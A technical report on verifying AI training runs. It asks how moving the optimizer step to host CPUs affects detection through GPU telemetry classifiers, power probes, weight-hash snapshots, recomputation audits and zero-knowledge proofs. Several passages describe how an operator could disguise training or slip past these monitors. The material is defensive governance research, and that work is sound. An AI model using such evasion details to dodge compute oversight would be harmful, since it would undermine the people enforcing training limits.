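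Muon remains difficult to run on the CPU. With the standard method, each Grace CPU would need about 8 seconds per step, compared with 5.9 seconds for the gradients. That is still a severe slowdown, though far better than the 87 seconds estimated for an A100 server's CPUs. The faster algorithm described earlier would cut the update to about 4 seconds. A verifier should therefore be less confident that a Muon run on superchips keeps its optimizer on the accelerators.

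NVIDIA's next superchip, the GB200, pairs one Grace CPU with two Blackwell GPUs, each about 2.5 times as fast as Hopper in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about five times as much GPU speed for the same CPU, so the slowdowns in the last column would be about five times as large, at just under 1% for the dense model and 14% for the sparse one. These are estimates from specifications, since Lian and colleagues tested only the GH200.

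The next generation has a new CPU, Vera. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Vera's link to its GPUs runs at 1.8 TB per second, twice the speed of the GH200's, and that NVIDIA claims Vera has double Grace's data processing performance. The GPUs are faster too, so offloading won't necessarily slow training less than it does on the GB200.

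### What attestation covers when the CPU is in the package

A verifier who can attest the GPU in a superchip can't necessarily attest the CPU, because the GPU's secret key doesn't cover the CPU, which needs its own protections. For confidential computing with these GPUs, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists only Intel and AMD processors that can run protected virtual machines, not Grace.

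Arm introduced an equivalent technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), with the generation of processor designs that includes Grace's cores, but Grace does not support it. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA fixed Grace's design before Arm had finished the specification and did not want to delay the product.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes NVIDIA's system as extending a protected area from the CPU to the GPU, but the GH200's CPU, Grace, has no protected area to extend. A verifier could at best get a signed report on the GPU and its firmware, with no matching report from Grace on the software it runs.

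The GB200 uses the same CPU, but whether it supports confidential computing is less clear. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential computing for containers (packaged applications), lists the B200, a Blackwell GPU, only with Intel or AMD processors. But a reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, says the lack of support is specific to the GB10, a small Grace-Blackwell chip, and doesn't apply to the whole family.

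In October 2026 NVIDIA extended confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell racks, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. On the same day NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, where a customer, such as an AI lab, rents whole servers and manages all the software on them. Grace has no protected virtual machines, so this is probably the mode that suits those racks.

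Confidential Bare Metal protects the customer from the owner of the data center. In NVIDIA's documentation, the customer's host software and administrators "remain trusted". A verifier of AI training can't make the same assumption, because the host software would include the optimizer. The mode could even hinder a verifier that had been relying on the data center's owner to observe what customers do, because the protections would limit what the owner can observe.

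On a GH200, the link between CPU and GPU runs inside the package, where an outside monitor cannot reach it, so any measurement of its traffic would have to come from counters on the chips themselves. NVIDIA also describes the link as memory-coherent, meaning the two processors can work on shared data without software keeping separate copies in agreement. This makes the amount of data in the GPU's own memory an even less reliable indicator of what the GPU is using.

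Vera, unlike Grace, has confidential computing built in, so the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack is the first of NVIDIA's joined CPU-GPU systems in which a verifier could reasonably expect signed evidence from both the CPUs and the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the rack as a single security domain. If the operator used the bare-metal mode, though, the verifier would again have to trust the operator's account of what the CPUs were running.

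## Experiments that recognize training from accelerator telemetry

A verifier who gets no signed report from the host CPU has to recognize training from the accelerators' behavior. Several groups have shown that readings such as power draw and memory use can reveal ordinary training runs. Most of their methods respond to the gradient computation, which stays on the accelerator when the optimizer moves to the host. But in the most detailed power measurements, the optimizer step distinguished training most clearly, so a detector built on them could lose accuracy when that step moves. None of these groups reports testing a run with its optimizer on the host CPU, so the effect of offloading on detection is still a prediction.

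### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the broadest test, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. (The paper's breakdown by category adds up to 149 or 152 workloads, but the run counts match the total.) Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. The largest training runs used models with 70 billion parameters and up to eight GPUs. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the GPU was doing.

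Once a second, they took nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs provide without slowing down the work:

- the share of time the GPU is busy, and the share of time its memory is busy
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the traffic sent and received over the PCIe link to the host

Their software calculated 166 statistics from these readings for each 30-second window. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not training. It was correct for 98.2% of windows. It missed about 1% of the training windows and wrongly labeled 3% of the others as training.

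At that false-alarm rate, if 10,000 GPUs were only serving models, the classifier would flag about 300 of them in every window. A verifier could require repeated alarms over several hours, but a workload that resembles training once will probably do so again.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on conditions missing from its training data. These tests are better evidence of how it might handle offloading. When they left out one GPU model, accuracy on that model was at least 99.4%. They also grouped the disguises into 20 families and left out one family at a time. For the four families that used several GPUs, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training. Detection of unseen disguises fell to an average of 43% to 87% when the evaders knew how the classifier worked.

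The multi-GPU result is encouraging because frontier training always uses many GPUs. But every test ran on a single server, and the workloads did not include a service answering many users at once, which a verifier would most often have to distinguish from training.

The results also assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings, so they apply to attested accelerators with protected usage records. In *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman plans a follow-up project that would guard against false readings by using external sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones and a current probe.

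### What the classifier responds to

None of the 166 statistics measures the optimizer step directly, and one reading per second is too slow to isolate it. In the H200 test described earlier, updating a model with 8 billion parameters took only 46 milliseconds. The useful signals are broader:

- **Energy.** The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it with a finished model. The classifier tracks the energy used over time.
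- **Power compared with memory.** The classifier measures how closely the two rise and fall together. It also tracks how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how soon it levels off.
- **Timing patterns.** Training repeats the same cycle of work at every step. The classifier looks for regular repetition in power, memory use and GPU activity.
- **Traffic.** The classifier uses the amount of data crossing the PCIe link and how much that amount varies.

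Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader can spread the energy use over time or train less, but cannot make training use as little energy as serving without giving up the weight update. They don't separate the backward pass, which uses almost all the extra energy, from the weight update, which can move to the host CPU. Their argument still holds for an offloaded run because the GPU still has to compute the gradients.

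However, energy alone cannot identify training, because the verifier doesn't know how many tokens the GPU has processed. Serving three tokens takes about as much computation as training on one. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap in the number of operations per byte of memory traffic. Of 286 ways of running a model without training it, 101 fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore needs data on how the readings change over time as well as their average levels.

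The version of the classifier proposed for real use first uses every statistic to determine whether the workload involves machine learning. If it does, the classifier distinguishes training from serving without using the absolute levels of memory use, power or clock speed. That should help with offloading, because lower memory use would not directly affect this second step as long as the amount stayed steady.

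The paper attributes part of the multi-GPU result to patterns in NVLink traffic, which passes directly between GPUs, but none of the nine readings measures that traffic. The classifier may instead have detected its effects on power and GPU activity. These effects should remain under offloading, since the GPUs still average their gradients.

The paper includes no run with CPU offloading in its description of workloads or its catalog of disguises. It reports 152 runs that used fully sharded training, in which GPUs divide up the weights and optimizer state. PyTorch has an offloading option for such runs, but the paper doesn't mention using it. The results therefore don't show whether the 98.2% accuracy would hold for training with CPU offloading.

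### A power probe that relies on the optimizer step

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, sampled power much more often. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took about 10 million readings per second for five seconds at a time. Since the verifier owns the probe, the operator cannot forge its readings in software. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A random forest distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computation with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

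Gargiulo and Kulp say that the optimizer update makes training stand out the most. The forward and backward passes keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while the speed of its memory limits the update. Power therefore dips during the update, and its fluctuations have a different mix of frequencies. The share of the signal above 20 kHz shows the difference:

| Phase | Share of signal power above 20 kHz |
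|---|---|
| Inference | 0.39% |
| Forward pass in training | 0.41% |
| Backward pass in training | 0.45% |
| Optimizer update | 1.47% |

By this measure the backward pass looks almost the same as inference. Other features could separate them, but Gargiulo and Kulp never tested training without an update on the GPU. Each of their training recordings contains at least one complete update.

In their tests on disguised training, the detection rate for the hardest disguise was between 48% and 88% when the classifier had not been trained on that disguise. Adding a rule to detect the optimizer's power dip raised the rate to at least 98%.

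An offloaded run would not produce the same dip. If the GPU waited for the host CPU, its power would still fall, but the signal would probably look like that of an idle chip. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to ignore idle periods because they would otherwise cause false alarms. A verifier who expects offloading would need to add examples of it to the training data and look for idle periods that recur at every step.

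The dip would also be much weaker in a large run, even with the optimizer on the GPU. Most models in this experiment updated all their weights after every 4,096 tokens, whereas in the earlier example with 1,024 GPUs, each GPU would update only about 98 million parameters, once every 5.9 seconds. At 28 bytes of memory traffic per parameter, each update would take an H100 less than a millisecond. The rule averages power over 20 milliseconds, so the dip would barely show, and a five-second recording might not contain an update. Offloading would therefore hide less from a verifier of frontier training than these single-GPU results suggest.

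The inference recordings cover only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation of answers. Like an optimizer update, generation depends heavily on memory speed, so it might resemble an update more than prompt processing does. The 97% accuracy may therefore not apply to a busy chatbot service.

### Slower measurements of power

A power meter at the entrance to a data center can detect many GPUs raising and lowering their power together, though it cannot distinguish the phases of one GPU's work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes looking for the cycle in which GPUs compute together at high power, then exchange gradients at lower power. The method follows this cycle even when its frequency drifts. In simulations where nobody tried to conceal training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data and wrongly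 flagged 1% of inference workloads. The meter has to take at least two readings per second.

This method doesn't rely on the optimizer step. If the GPUs waited for their host CPUs, each low-power period would last longer, which could make the cycle easier to see. Delayed parameter update would remove some of that waiting, but the GPUs would still have to average their gradients at every step.

The length of a step is a bigger concern. Kimpson and colleagues search for cycles that repeat about every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds (0.3 to 1.7 Hz), so a 5.9-second step falls outside their range. The meter might still pick up weaker signals at multiples of the main frequency, but extending the search to lower frequencies would be safer, and they note that a verifier can do this by analyzing longer stretches of data. A verifier concerned about offloading has a particular reason to do so, because offloading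 works best with large batches, which often mean long steps.

The method detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can cause false positives. All the evidence comes from simulations, which don't cover asynchronous training, where GPUs don't wait for each other at every step.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, trains a verifier only on single-GPU power traces from training Llama language models, then measures how closely a new trace resembles them. Traces from training Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama examples, and inference traces were further away. Traces from BERT, an older type of language model, were near the boundary.

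But the verifier also placed the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, far from the examples. A poor match can therefore mean unfamiliar training rather than no training. Offloaded training might also match poorly, particularly if offloading adds long pauses. The approach works better for declared runs, because a close match supports the operator's claim and a poor match can prompt further questions.

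Power can also help check how much computation a declared run used. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size*, a project supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, tested 88 training configurations on two V100 GPUs. A linear formula based on GPU power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the GPUs to the formula raised the error to 15.1%, but a small neural network that used all three signals had an error of 10.4%.

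Offloading should make little difference to such an estimate for a large run, because it removes less than a millionth of the operations. Long pauses could still cause errors in software that treats each one as the end of a job. To avoid that, a verifier should add up each GPU's energy use over days instead of relying on automatic detection of when jobs start and stop.

### Probes and rules for clusters

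The methods described so far need either trustworthy readings or a meter outside the operator's control. Monfared and colleagues asked what a verifier could learn without trusted hardware. Their method measures how long the GPU takes to solve a given problem, which is longer if other work is competing for the same resources.

Three of their probes test the GPU's computing capacity. One runs a search that the GPU can split among many threads, another runs a chain of calculations that it must do in order, and the third runs the large matrix multiplications that dominate AI workloads. These probes should still respond to offloaded training, because the GPU still computes the gradients. However, they show that a chip is busy but not what it is doing. Monfared and colleagues tested the probes alongside models that were generating text, not training, and did not measure false-alarm or missed-detection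 rates.

The memory probe is more sensitive to offloading. It works as follows:

1. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data.
2. At unpredictable times, the verifier asks for a calculation that needs the data.
3. If the operator has moved the data to the host to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link, and the answer comes late.

With 60 GB of random data on an H100, the delay exceeded 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. A 72-billion-parameter model that was only generating text also caused the delay, so the probe measures memory pressure rather than training.

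Ordinary training of a 3-billion-parameter model with Adam needs 48 GB before activations, so it cannot share an 80 GB H100 with 60 GB of random data. Moving the gradients and optimizer state to the host reduces this to 6 GB, which leaves 14 GB for activations alongside the random data. The probe would probably detect the ordinary run but could miss the offloaded one. In the 1,024-GPU example, offloading frees only about 1.4 GB on each GPU, so it would seldom change the result.

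*TRACE artifact* contains the code and data for a study of when telemetry from whole clusters lets an auditor detect a large training run, rule one out, or attribute one to somebody. TRACE stands for Telemetry Rules for Accelerator-Cluster Evidence. The study defines 15 types of observation and rules for combining them. The researchers tested these rules on 20,284 artificial cases and collected telemetry from a real cluster during 19 periods with known workloads.

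The artificial cases cannot show how well the rules detect training, because the expected answers use the same thresholds as the rules. A high score shows only that the code is consistent with itself, as the project's documentation explains. The documentation doesn't mention offloading. TRACE is still useful because it includes software for running known workloads on a cluster and recording their telemetry, which a test of offloading would need.

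### What offloading should do to each signal

The table gives predictions based on the arithmetic and throughput measurements in earlier sections. Nobody has confirmed them with a classifier.

| Signal | Predicted effect of offloading | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory in use | Falls | One or a few GPUs that would otherwise hold all the optimizer state |
| Growth in memory early in a run | Shrinks | Software that creates the optimizer state at the first update |
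| Traffic between GPU and host | Rises | Small batches |
| GPU energy per step | Stays nearly the same | Small batches, where the GPU's own update takes a noticeable share of the step |
| Pauses between steps | Become longer, unless the software overlaps the update with GPU work | Small batches, sparse models and Muon |
| Traffic between GPUs | Stays the same | No large change expected |
| Power dip from the optimizer step | Disappears or becomes an idle period | One or a few GPUs |
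| Host CPU power | Rises | Small batches |

Moving the optimizer step to the host may hurt Rahman and Tajdari's classifier most through its effect on memory. PyTorch's Adam creates its two running averages at the first update, so GPU memory use jumps soon after training begins, and the classifier could be using that jump. With the averages on the host, the jump would disappear, although activations would still cause some variation in memory use.

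The other changes could help the verifier. A rise in host traffic as large as the one Hanindhito and colleagues measured should be obvious in the PCIe readings. But a classifier trained without examples of offloading might not classify it as training, since loading data or moving users' stored conversations also creates host traffic.

Host traffic would be harder to notice in large runs. In the 1,024-GPU example, the transfers take only 12 milliseconds of each step. If each PCIe reading covers a small part of a second, most readings would miss the transfers.

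Pauses follow the same pattern. A GPU that waits 2.6 seconds for an update will show an obvious drop in activity even at one reading per second, but a 0.18-second wait would usually be averaged out at that rate. Lian and colleagues measured almost no idle time with SuperOffload on superchips, so longer pauses would not be a dependable sign of offloading there.

Rahman and Tajdari's measurements at the wall socket suggest another way to detect the work on the CPU. On one desktop computer, everything except the GPU used about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary machine learning and scientific workloads, but 180 to 230 watts in some of the disguised runs that kept the CPU busy. The GPU's own readings included none of this extra power.

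Offloaded training with small batches should have a similar effect. In the 1,024-GPU example, the CPUs would update weights only about 3% of the time. If a server's CPUs drew an extra 400 watts during updates (an assumed figure), the server's average power draw would rise by about 12 watts, and its GPUs can draw more than 5,000. A meter for the whole server would be unlikely to detect that increase.

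Offloading should change the telemetry most when batches are small, and some of those changes would make training easier to detect. With large batches, nearly every signal stays the same, so a classifier that recognizes large training runs by their gradient computation and its periodic timing should still recognize them with the optimizer on the host. This prediction is least certain for tests on one or a few GPUs, where memory use and the optimizer's power dip matter most.

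### An experiment that would settle the question

A researcher could test these predictions with pairs of runs that differ only in where the optimizer step runs. Both runs in a pair would use the same model, data, batch size, numerical precision and number of GPUs. They would also have to handle activations the same way. People who offload the optimizer step often use the freed GPU memory to store activations instead of recomputing them, and that would also change the telemetry.

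A third version of each run could keep the optimizer state on the host but perform the update on the GPU. If detection fell in this version too, the cause would be lower memory use or the extra transfers. If it fell only when the CPU performed the update, the cause would be either the absence of the optimizer step from the GPU's telemetry or the GPU's wait for the CPU.

The researcher should train the classifier on ordinary training and inference runs of other models, excluding these and all other offloaded runs, and fix its alarm threshold before the test. The test also needs inference runs with heavy host traffic, to check that the classifier doesn't flag a GPU just because it exchanges a lot of data with its host.

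The experiments should vary batch size from a few thousand tokens to at least half a million, since it determines the traffic and the pauses. They should cover dense and sparse models, on PCIe servers and on superchips, with and without delayed parameter update. The researcher should report each combination separately, because a high average could hide a failure in the large-batch runs that matter most to a verifier.

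The researcher should count results by whole run, because windows from the same run are not independent. If the classifier detected all of 100 offloaded runs in one of these combinations, the researcher could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3% of such runs. On eight GPUs, 100 pairs of five-minute runs would take about 133 GPU-hours, slightly more than the roughly 117 that Rahman and Tajdari used for their whole study.

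If detection did fall, the researcher should retrain the classifier with offloaded runs of other models and repeat the test. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned to detect every disguise once it was trained on examples, so retraining might quickly restore detection if the only problem was that offloaded runs were unfamiliar. If detection was still worse after retraining, that would mean the accelerator readings no longer contain enough information, and the verifier would need evidence from the host or the weights.

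## Verification designs that check weights, memory and recomputed work

Classifiers infer training from side effects such as power draw. Other designs examine the weights in a chip's memory, or repeat some of the operator's work and compare the results. Where the optimizer step runs makes little difference when these designs are used to catch undeclared runs, because they check for the step's result or for the gradient computation. It matters more for declared runs, because the verifier must reproduce the update and therefore needs the optimizer state.

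### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that accelerators keep a record of the weights they have held:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, the accelerator's firmware briefly stops the chip.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. It stores the hash where only firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
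3. The chip also sends a copy of the weights to the host CPU, and the operator keeps that copy in its own storage.
4. Later, the verifier inspects a random sample of chips, reads the hashes, and asks the operator for the matching weights and an account of how it produced them.

The snapshot times have to be random, or the operator could swap in other weights just before a snapshot. The host CPU doesn't have to be trustworthy, because an altered copy of the weights would no longer match the hash.

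Running the optimizer step on the host doesn't defeat this check, because the accelerator needs the new weights for its next forward pass. To see what happens to the fingerprint, suppose an operator may serve only one approved model, which has three weights, each stored as a 16-bit code between 0 and 65,535. The operator trains the model for one step with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, which lowers each weight by about 0.0001.

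| Approved weight | Code | After the update | Stored as | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14,336 | 0.4999 | 0.5 | 14,336 |
| 0.25 | 13,312 | 0.2499 | 0.24988 | 13,311 |
| 0.75 | 14,848 | 0.7499 | 0.75 | 14,848 |

A toy fingerprint adds the first code, twice the second and three times the third, then takes the remainder after dividing by 997. The approved model's sum is 85,504, which leaves 759, and the updated model's is 85,502, which leaves 757. Two of the three weights round back to their old values, but the change in the other is enough to change the fingerprint. A CPU that computed the same update would produce the same codes and the same mismatch. A real hash such as SHA-256 works on billions of weights, and nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights with the same fingerprint.

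A hash mismatch shows that the chip held something other than the approved model, but not that the chip was training a model. A newer version of the model or a copy compressed to fewer bits would also fail the check. But if the rule allows only approved models, the operator has to explain any mismatch. The hash also has to cover adapters, because adapter fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged.

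The verifier doesn't need to inspect many chips. In Shavit's analysis, the chance that a randomly chosen chip reveals a run is the share of chips used in the run multiplied by the chance that a participating chip took a snapshot during it. Suppose an operator uses 1,024 of its 10,000 accelerators for a hidden 30-day run. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 1,024 chips would have at least one from the run. Each inspected chip would then have a 9.7% chance of revealing the run, and inspecting 23 would give the verifier a 90% chance of catching it. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, assuming ten million chips in total.

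Finding the weights in memory is harder, because different programs store them in different places. Shavit suggests that the chip could also log the program it was running, so the verifier can later work out where the weights were. The verifier also has no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate, so Shavit would exempt some chips from snapshots until someone solves that problem.

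Some offloading systems, such as those by Yang and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues, keep weights in host memory until the GPU needs them. A snapshot of accelerator memory alone would then contain only part of the model. One changed layer is enough to cause a mismatch, but a careful design would also hash any weights the accelerator reads from the host.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

Snapshots depend on firmware that the verifier trusts. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a design in which the operator and the verifier never have to trust the same chip, because each relies on processors of its own. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, like Scher and colleagues, and wrote the 2026 working paper with rival states in mind. The verifier monitors what enters and leaves a group of servers:

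1. Network taps, which are simple devices that copy traffic, hash everything that crosses the group's ordinary network connection. The verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself and a record of what it was, such as the answer to a particular prompt.
3. The verifier chooses hashes at random, and the operator puts the matching data into an isolated auditing system inside its own data center.
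4. At least three computers there repeat the claimed computation. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust one of them, and the system releases a verdict only if all of them agree.

For serving, a group could consist of a few hundred accelerators and their hosts. Gradients sent from an accelerator to its own host, or averaged within the group, would never cross a tap. The taps would therefore record the same traffic whether the optimizer ran on the GPUs or the hosts' CPUs. If the operator used CPUs outside the group, the gradients and the new weights would have to cross a tap, which would give the verifier more evidence.

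Sampling requires few checks, and the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the data center. If a share p of the operator's reports is false, n checks find at least one false report with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 checks with no failures, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of reports are false, and after 3,000 checks, no more than about 0.1%. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

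### Why training would leave a gap in the accounts

Sampling tests only the work that the operator reports. To find unreported training, the verifier has to check whether the reported work accounts for the time and memory the accelerators used. Cankaya calls this resource accounting, but the working paper doesn't yet explain in detail how to do it.

Suppose an operator trains a model on chips that it describes as serving an approved one. It has to report some work for that time. If it reports requests that it never processed, the answers must still match when the verifier repeats them. To get the right answers, the operator has to run the approved model, which takes up the time it wanted for training. (The verifier should discount repeated requests, since the operator could simply look up the earlier answers.)

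The forward pass, which resembles processing a long prompt and could even use the approved weights in the first step, accounts for only about a third of the operations in a training step. The rest belong to the backward pass, which has no counterpart in serving. After the first update, the forward pass also uses changed weights, so an exact replay with the approved model would fail too. All of this holds wherever the optimizer step runs.

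The argument fails if too much accelerator time remains unexplained, and the amount that can be tolerated depends on the size of the facility and the limit the verifier is enforcing. The table assumes each accelerator performs 400 trillion operations per second for a year. It uses the cap of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose and the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵.

| Accelerators | Operations in a year | Unexplained share that allows a run of 10²⁴ | Unexplained share that allows a run of 10²⁵ |
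|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.7% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.08% | 0.8% |

An accounting error of 1% would be tolerable at the smallest facility, but at one with 100,000 accelerators, the unaccounted compute would be enough for a training run above the EU's threshold.

Getting the error that low will be difficult because a chip's arithmetic units are often idle while it generates answers. If generating answers used 30% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed (an illustrative figure), counting only arithmetic would leave 70% unexplained. Cankaya therefore also proposes comparing memory use and memory traffic with the reported work. The verifier also needs to know how fast the operator's software should run. If the chips could have done the reported work in 90% of the time they took, the remaining 10% is unexplained.

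Physical isolation gives the verifier some protection against accounting errors. An operator that secretly trained a model would still have to get it out of the group. Cankaya considers it feasible to keep hidden channels, such as radio signals or power-line fluctuations, below the range of kilobits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, sending the 16-bit weights of a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 50 years. If the operator used the model inside the group instead, its answers would pass through a tap and fail the replay.

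This design has an optional memory check that covers the storage where an offloaded optimizer keeps its state, unlike the GPU-only probe by Monfared and colleagues. The verifier fills the accelerators' memory, the hosts' memory and the disks with random data, then asks for random pieces of it under a deadline. Cankaya estimates that filling the accelerator and host memory of one group would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours.

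In the 100-billion-parameter example, Adam's state takes up 1.2 TB across the hosts. To resume training after a full check, the operator would have to send that data past a tap before the check and bring it back afterward. The check works only if the operator can't answer with data held on another machine. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's by response time, so the verifier might have to disconnect the servers during the check.

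### Replaying a declared run in blocks

A verifier can test an operator's declaration of a training run by repeating parts of the run. Shavit suggests choosing pairs of saved checkpoints that are a few steps apart, retraining from the first and checking that the result is close to the second. With Adam, the checkpoints have to include the optimizer state as well as the weights.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system called AFTUNE that does this in smaller pieces. They designed it for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model and want to know that the company did the work as agreed. AFTUNE divides a run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps:

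- During training, the company saves the activations and gradients at the edges of each block, along with the weights and optimizer state at its start and end. It sends hashes of all these to the customer.
- Afterward, the customer picks blocks at random. An enclave, a protected area on a CPU that the machine's other software cannot alter, loads the saved data for each one.
- The enclave repeats the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer step, then compares the results with the saved values, allowing for small rounding differences.

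The company can't know in advance which blocks the customer will check. If it had tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking 10 at random would catch it about 65% of the time.

Adam makes the records larger and the replay slower. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using AdamW and plain gradient descent, and in their tests plain gradient descent had much less state to save.

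| | Gradient descent | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time for recording | 21% | 33% |
| Storage for 2,048 training examples | 146 GB | 207 GB |
| Time to replay one block | 48 s | 83 s |

This overhead comes from Adam's state, so the operator incurs it wherever the optimizer runs. Moving the update to the host changes what the verifier needs to know about the arithmetic, because a processor can multiply and add with one rounding or two, and the last digit of the result may differ. AFTUNE's tolerance should cover such differences, since AFTUNE already compares GPU training with a replay on a CPU.

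If the company saves checkpoints only occasionally to reduce storage, it has to rebuild the missing states bit for bit, or their hashes won't match. For an offloaded run, that means using the same optimizer code on an equivalent CPU. Adam's update is element-wise, so dividing it among more CPU threads doesn't change the result. Gradient clipping depends on the combined size of all the gradients, which can't be calculated from a block with only a few layers, so the operator would have to record it.

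A checkpoint must also include any gradients that the CPU is holding but has not yet applied, as can happen under ZenFlow. If the operator declares these details and any delay in the updates, an offloaded run can be checked as well as any other. But replay tests only the runs that the verifier knows about, so it would not reveal a second, undeclared one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes a way to make such proofs practical for large training runs. The operator first publishes hashes of its training procedure, its data and the starting weights. During training, the GPUs hash some of their intermediate results, and network taps hash the messages between servers. The verifier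 picks steps at random, and the operator must prove that the declared procedure produced the hashed values.

The declared procedure includes the optimizer. Each proof checks that the new weights follow from the old weights and the gradient, and for Adam it must also cover the two running averages. The design lists optimizer state among the data needed to rebuild a step from a checkpoint, but its storage estimate of 81 TB for 100 steps of a model with 405 billion parameters counts only 16-bit weights. Storing the 12 bytes of optimizer state per parameter for every step instead would take about 490 TB.

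With this kind of proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust the CPU. The taps can't capture gradients that cross a server's internal link to the host, but the operator still has to prove that the inputs and outputs fit the declared optimizer. The procedure specifies the hardware and its rounding rules, so an offloaded run would have to declare the CPU's rules as well. That should add little computation, because matrix multiplication accounts for more than 99% of the proof's work. Adam needs mainly square roots and divisions, for which the design already has components. Muon would add more because it uses matrix multiplication.

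Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose counting the exchanges between servers to check whether an operator trained for more steps than it declared. The count relies on communication during the forward and backward passes and on gradient averaging, so it works the same way when the optimizer runs on the host. It works only if the run spans several servers that communicate at every step.

The system would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Most of that comes from making the GPUs produce identical results every time, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100s. The proofs would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run if the verifier only needed to check a compute limit.

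Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept of the design to take about 36 months. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, and if that proves impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The first version also excludes sparse models and reinforcement learning, which leaves out much of current frontier training.

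### Limits on the links between accelerators

A rule could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast accelerators can exchange data. Shavit mentions this as a way to exempt chips used for teaching and small-scale research from monitoring. The verifier would have less need to record what these chips do if their connections were too slow for large training runs.

Such a limit constrains gradient averaging wherever the update runs. In the example with 100 billion parameters and 1,024 GPUs, each GPU sends about 50 GB to GPUs in other servers at every step. If a rule allowed each GPU to send only 1 GB per second out of its server, the exchange would take 50 seconds, compared with 5.9 seconds for computing the gradients. Moving the optimizer to the host wouldn't reduce the total traffic. If every host updated the whole model, the hosts would no longer have to share new weights,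 but each would need the complete averaged gradient instead.

The limit has to cover all traffic that leaves the server or group, because a limit on only the direct links between accelerators would miss gradients sent through the host's network card.

Larger batches weaken the limit because the GPUs average their gradients less often. With 64 million tokens per batch instead of 4 million, computing the gradients would take 94 seconds, long enough to overlap with most of a 50-second exchange, but batches that large usually make training less efficient. Shavit also cites research suggesting that large-scale training over slow connections may be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive.

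The size of the group matters as much as the speed of its links. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 256 accelerators could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than four months without sending anything outside the group. A limit on outside links would therefore enforce the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues only if the groups were much smaller or the verifier also checked what happened inside them.

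### Whether to attest the host as well

None of these designs depends on observing the optimizer step as it runs on an accelerator. Snapshots show the step's result, and resource accounting checks for unexplained work. Block replay and zero-knowledge proofs do check the step itself, but only for a declared run, and they can check it afterward, whichever processor ran it. The published method that comes closest to depending on such observation is the rule that Gargiulo and Kulp added to their power classifier, which checks for the dip in GPU power during the update.

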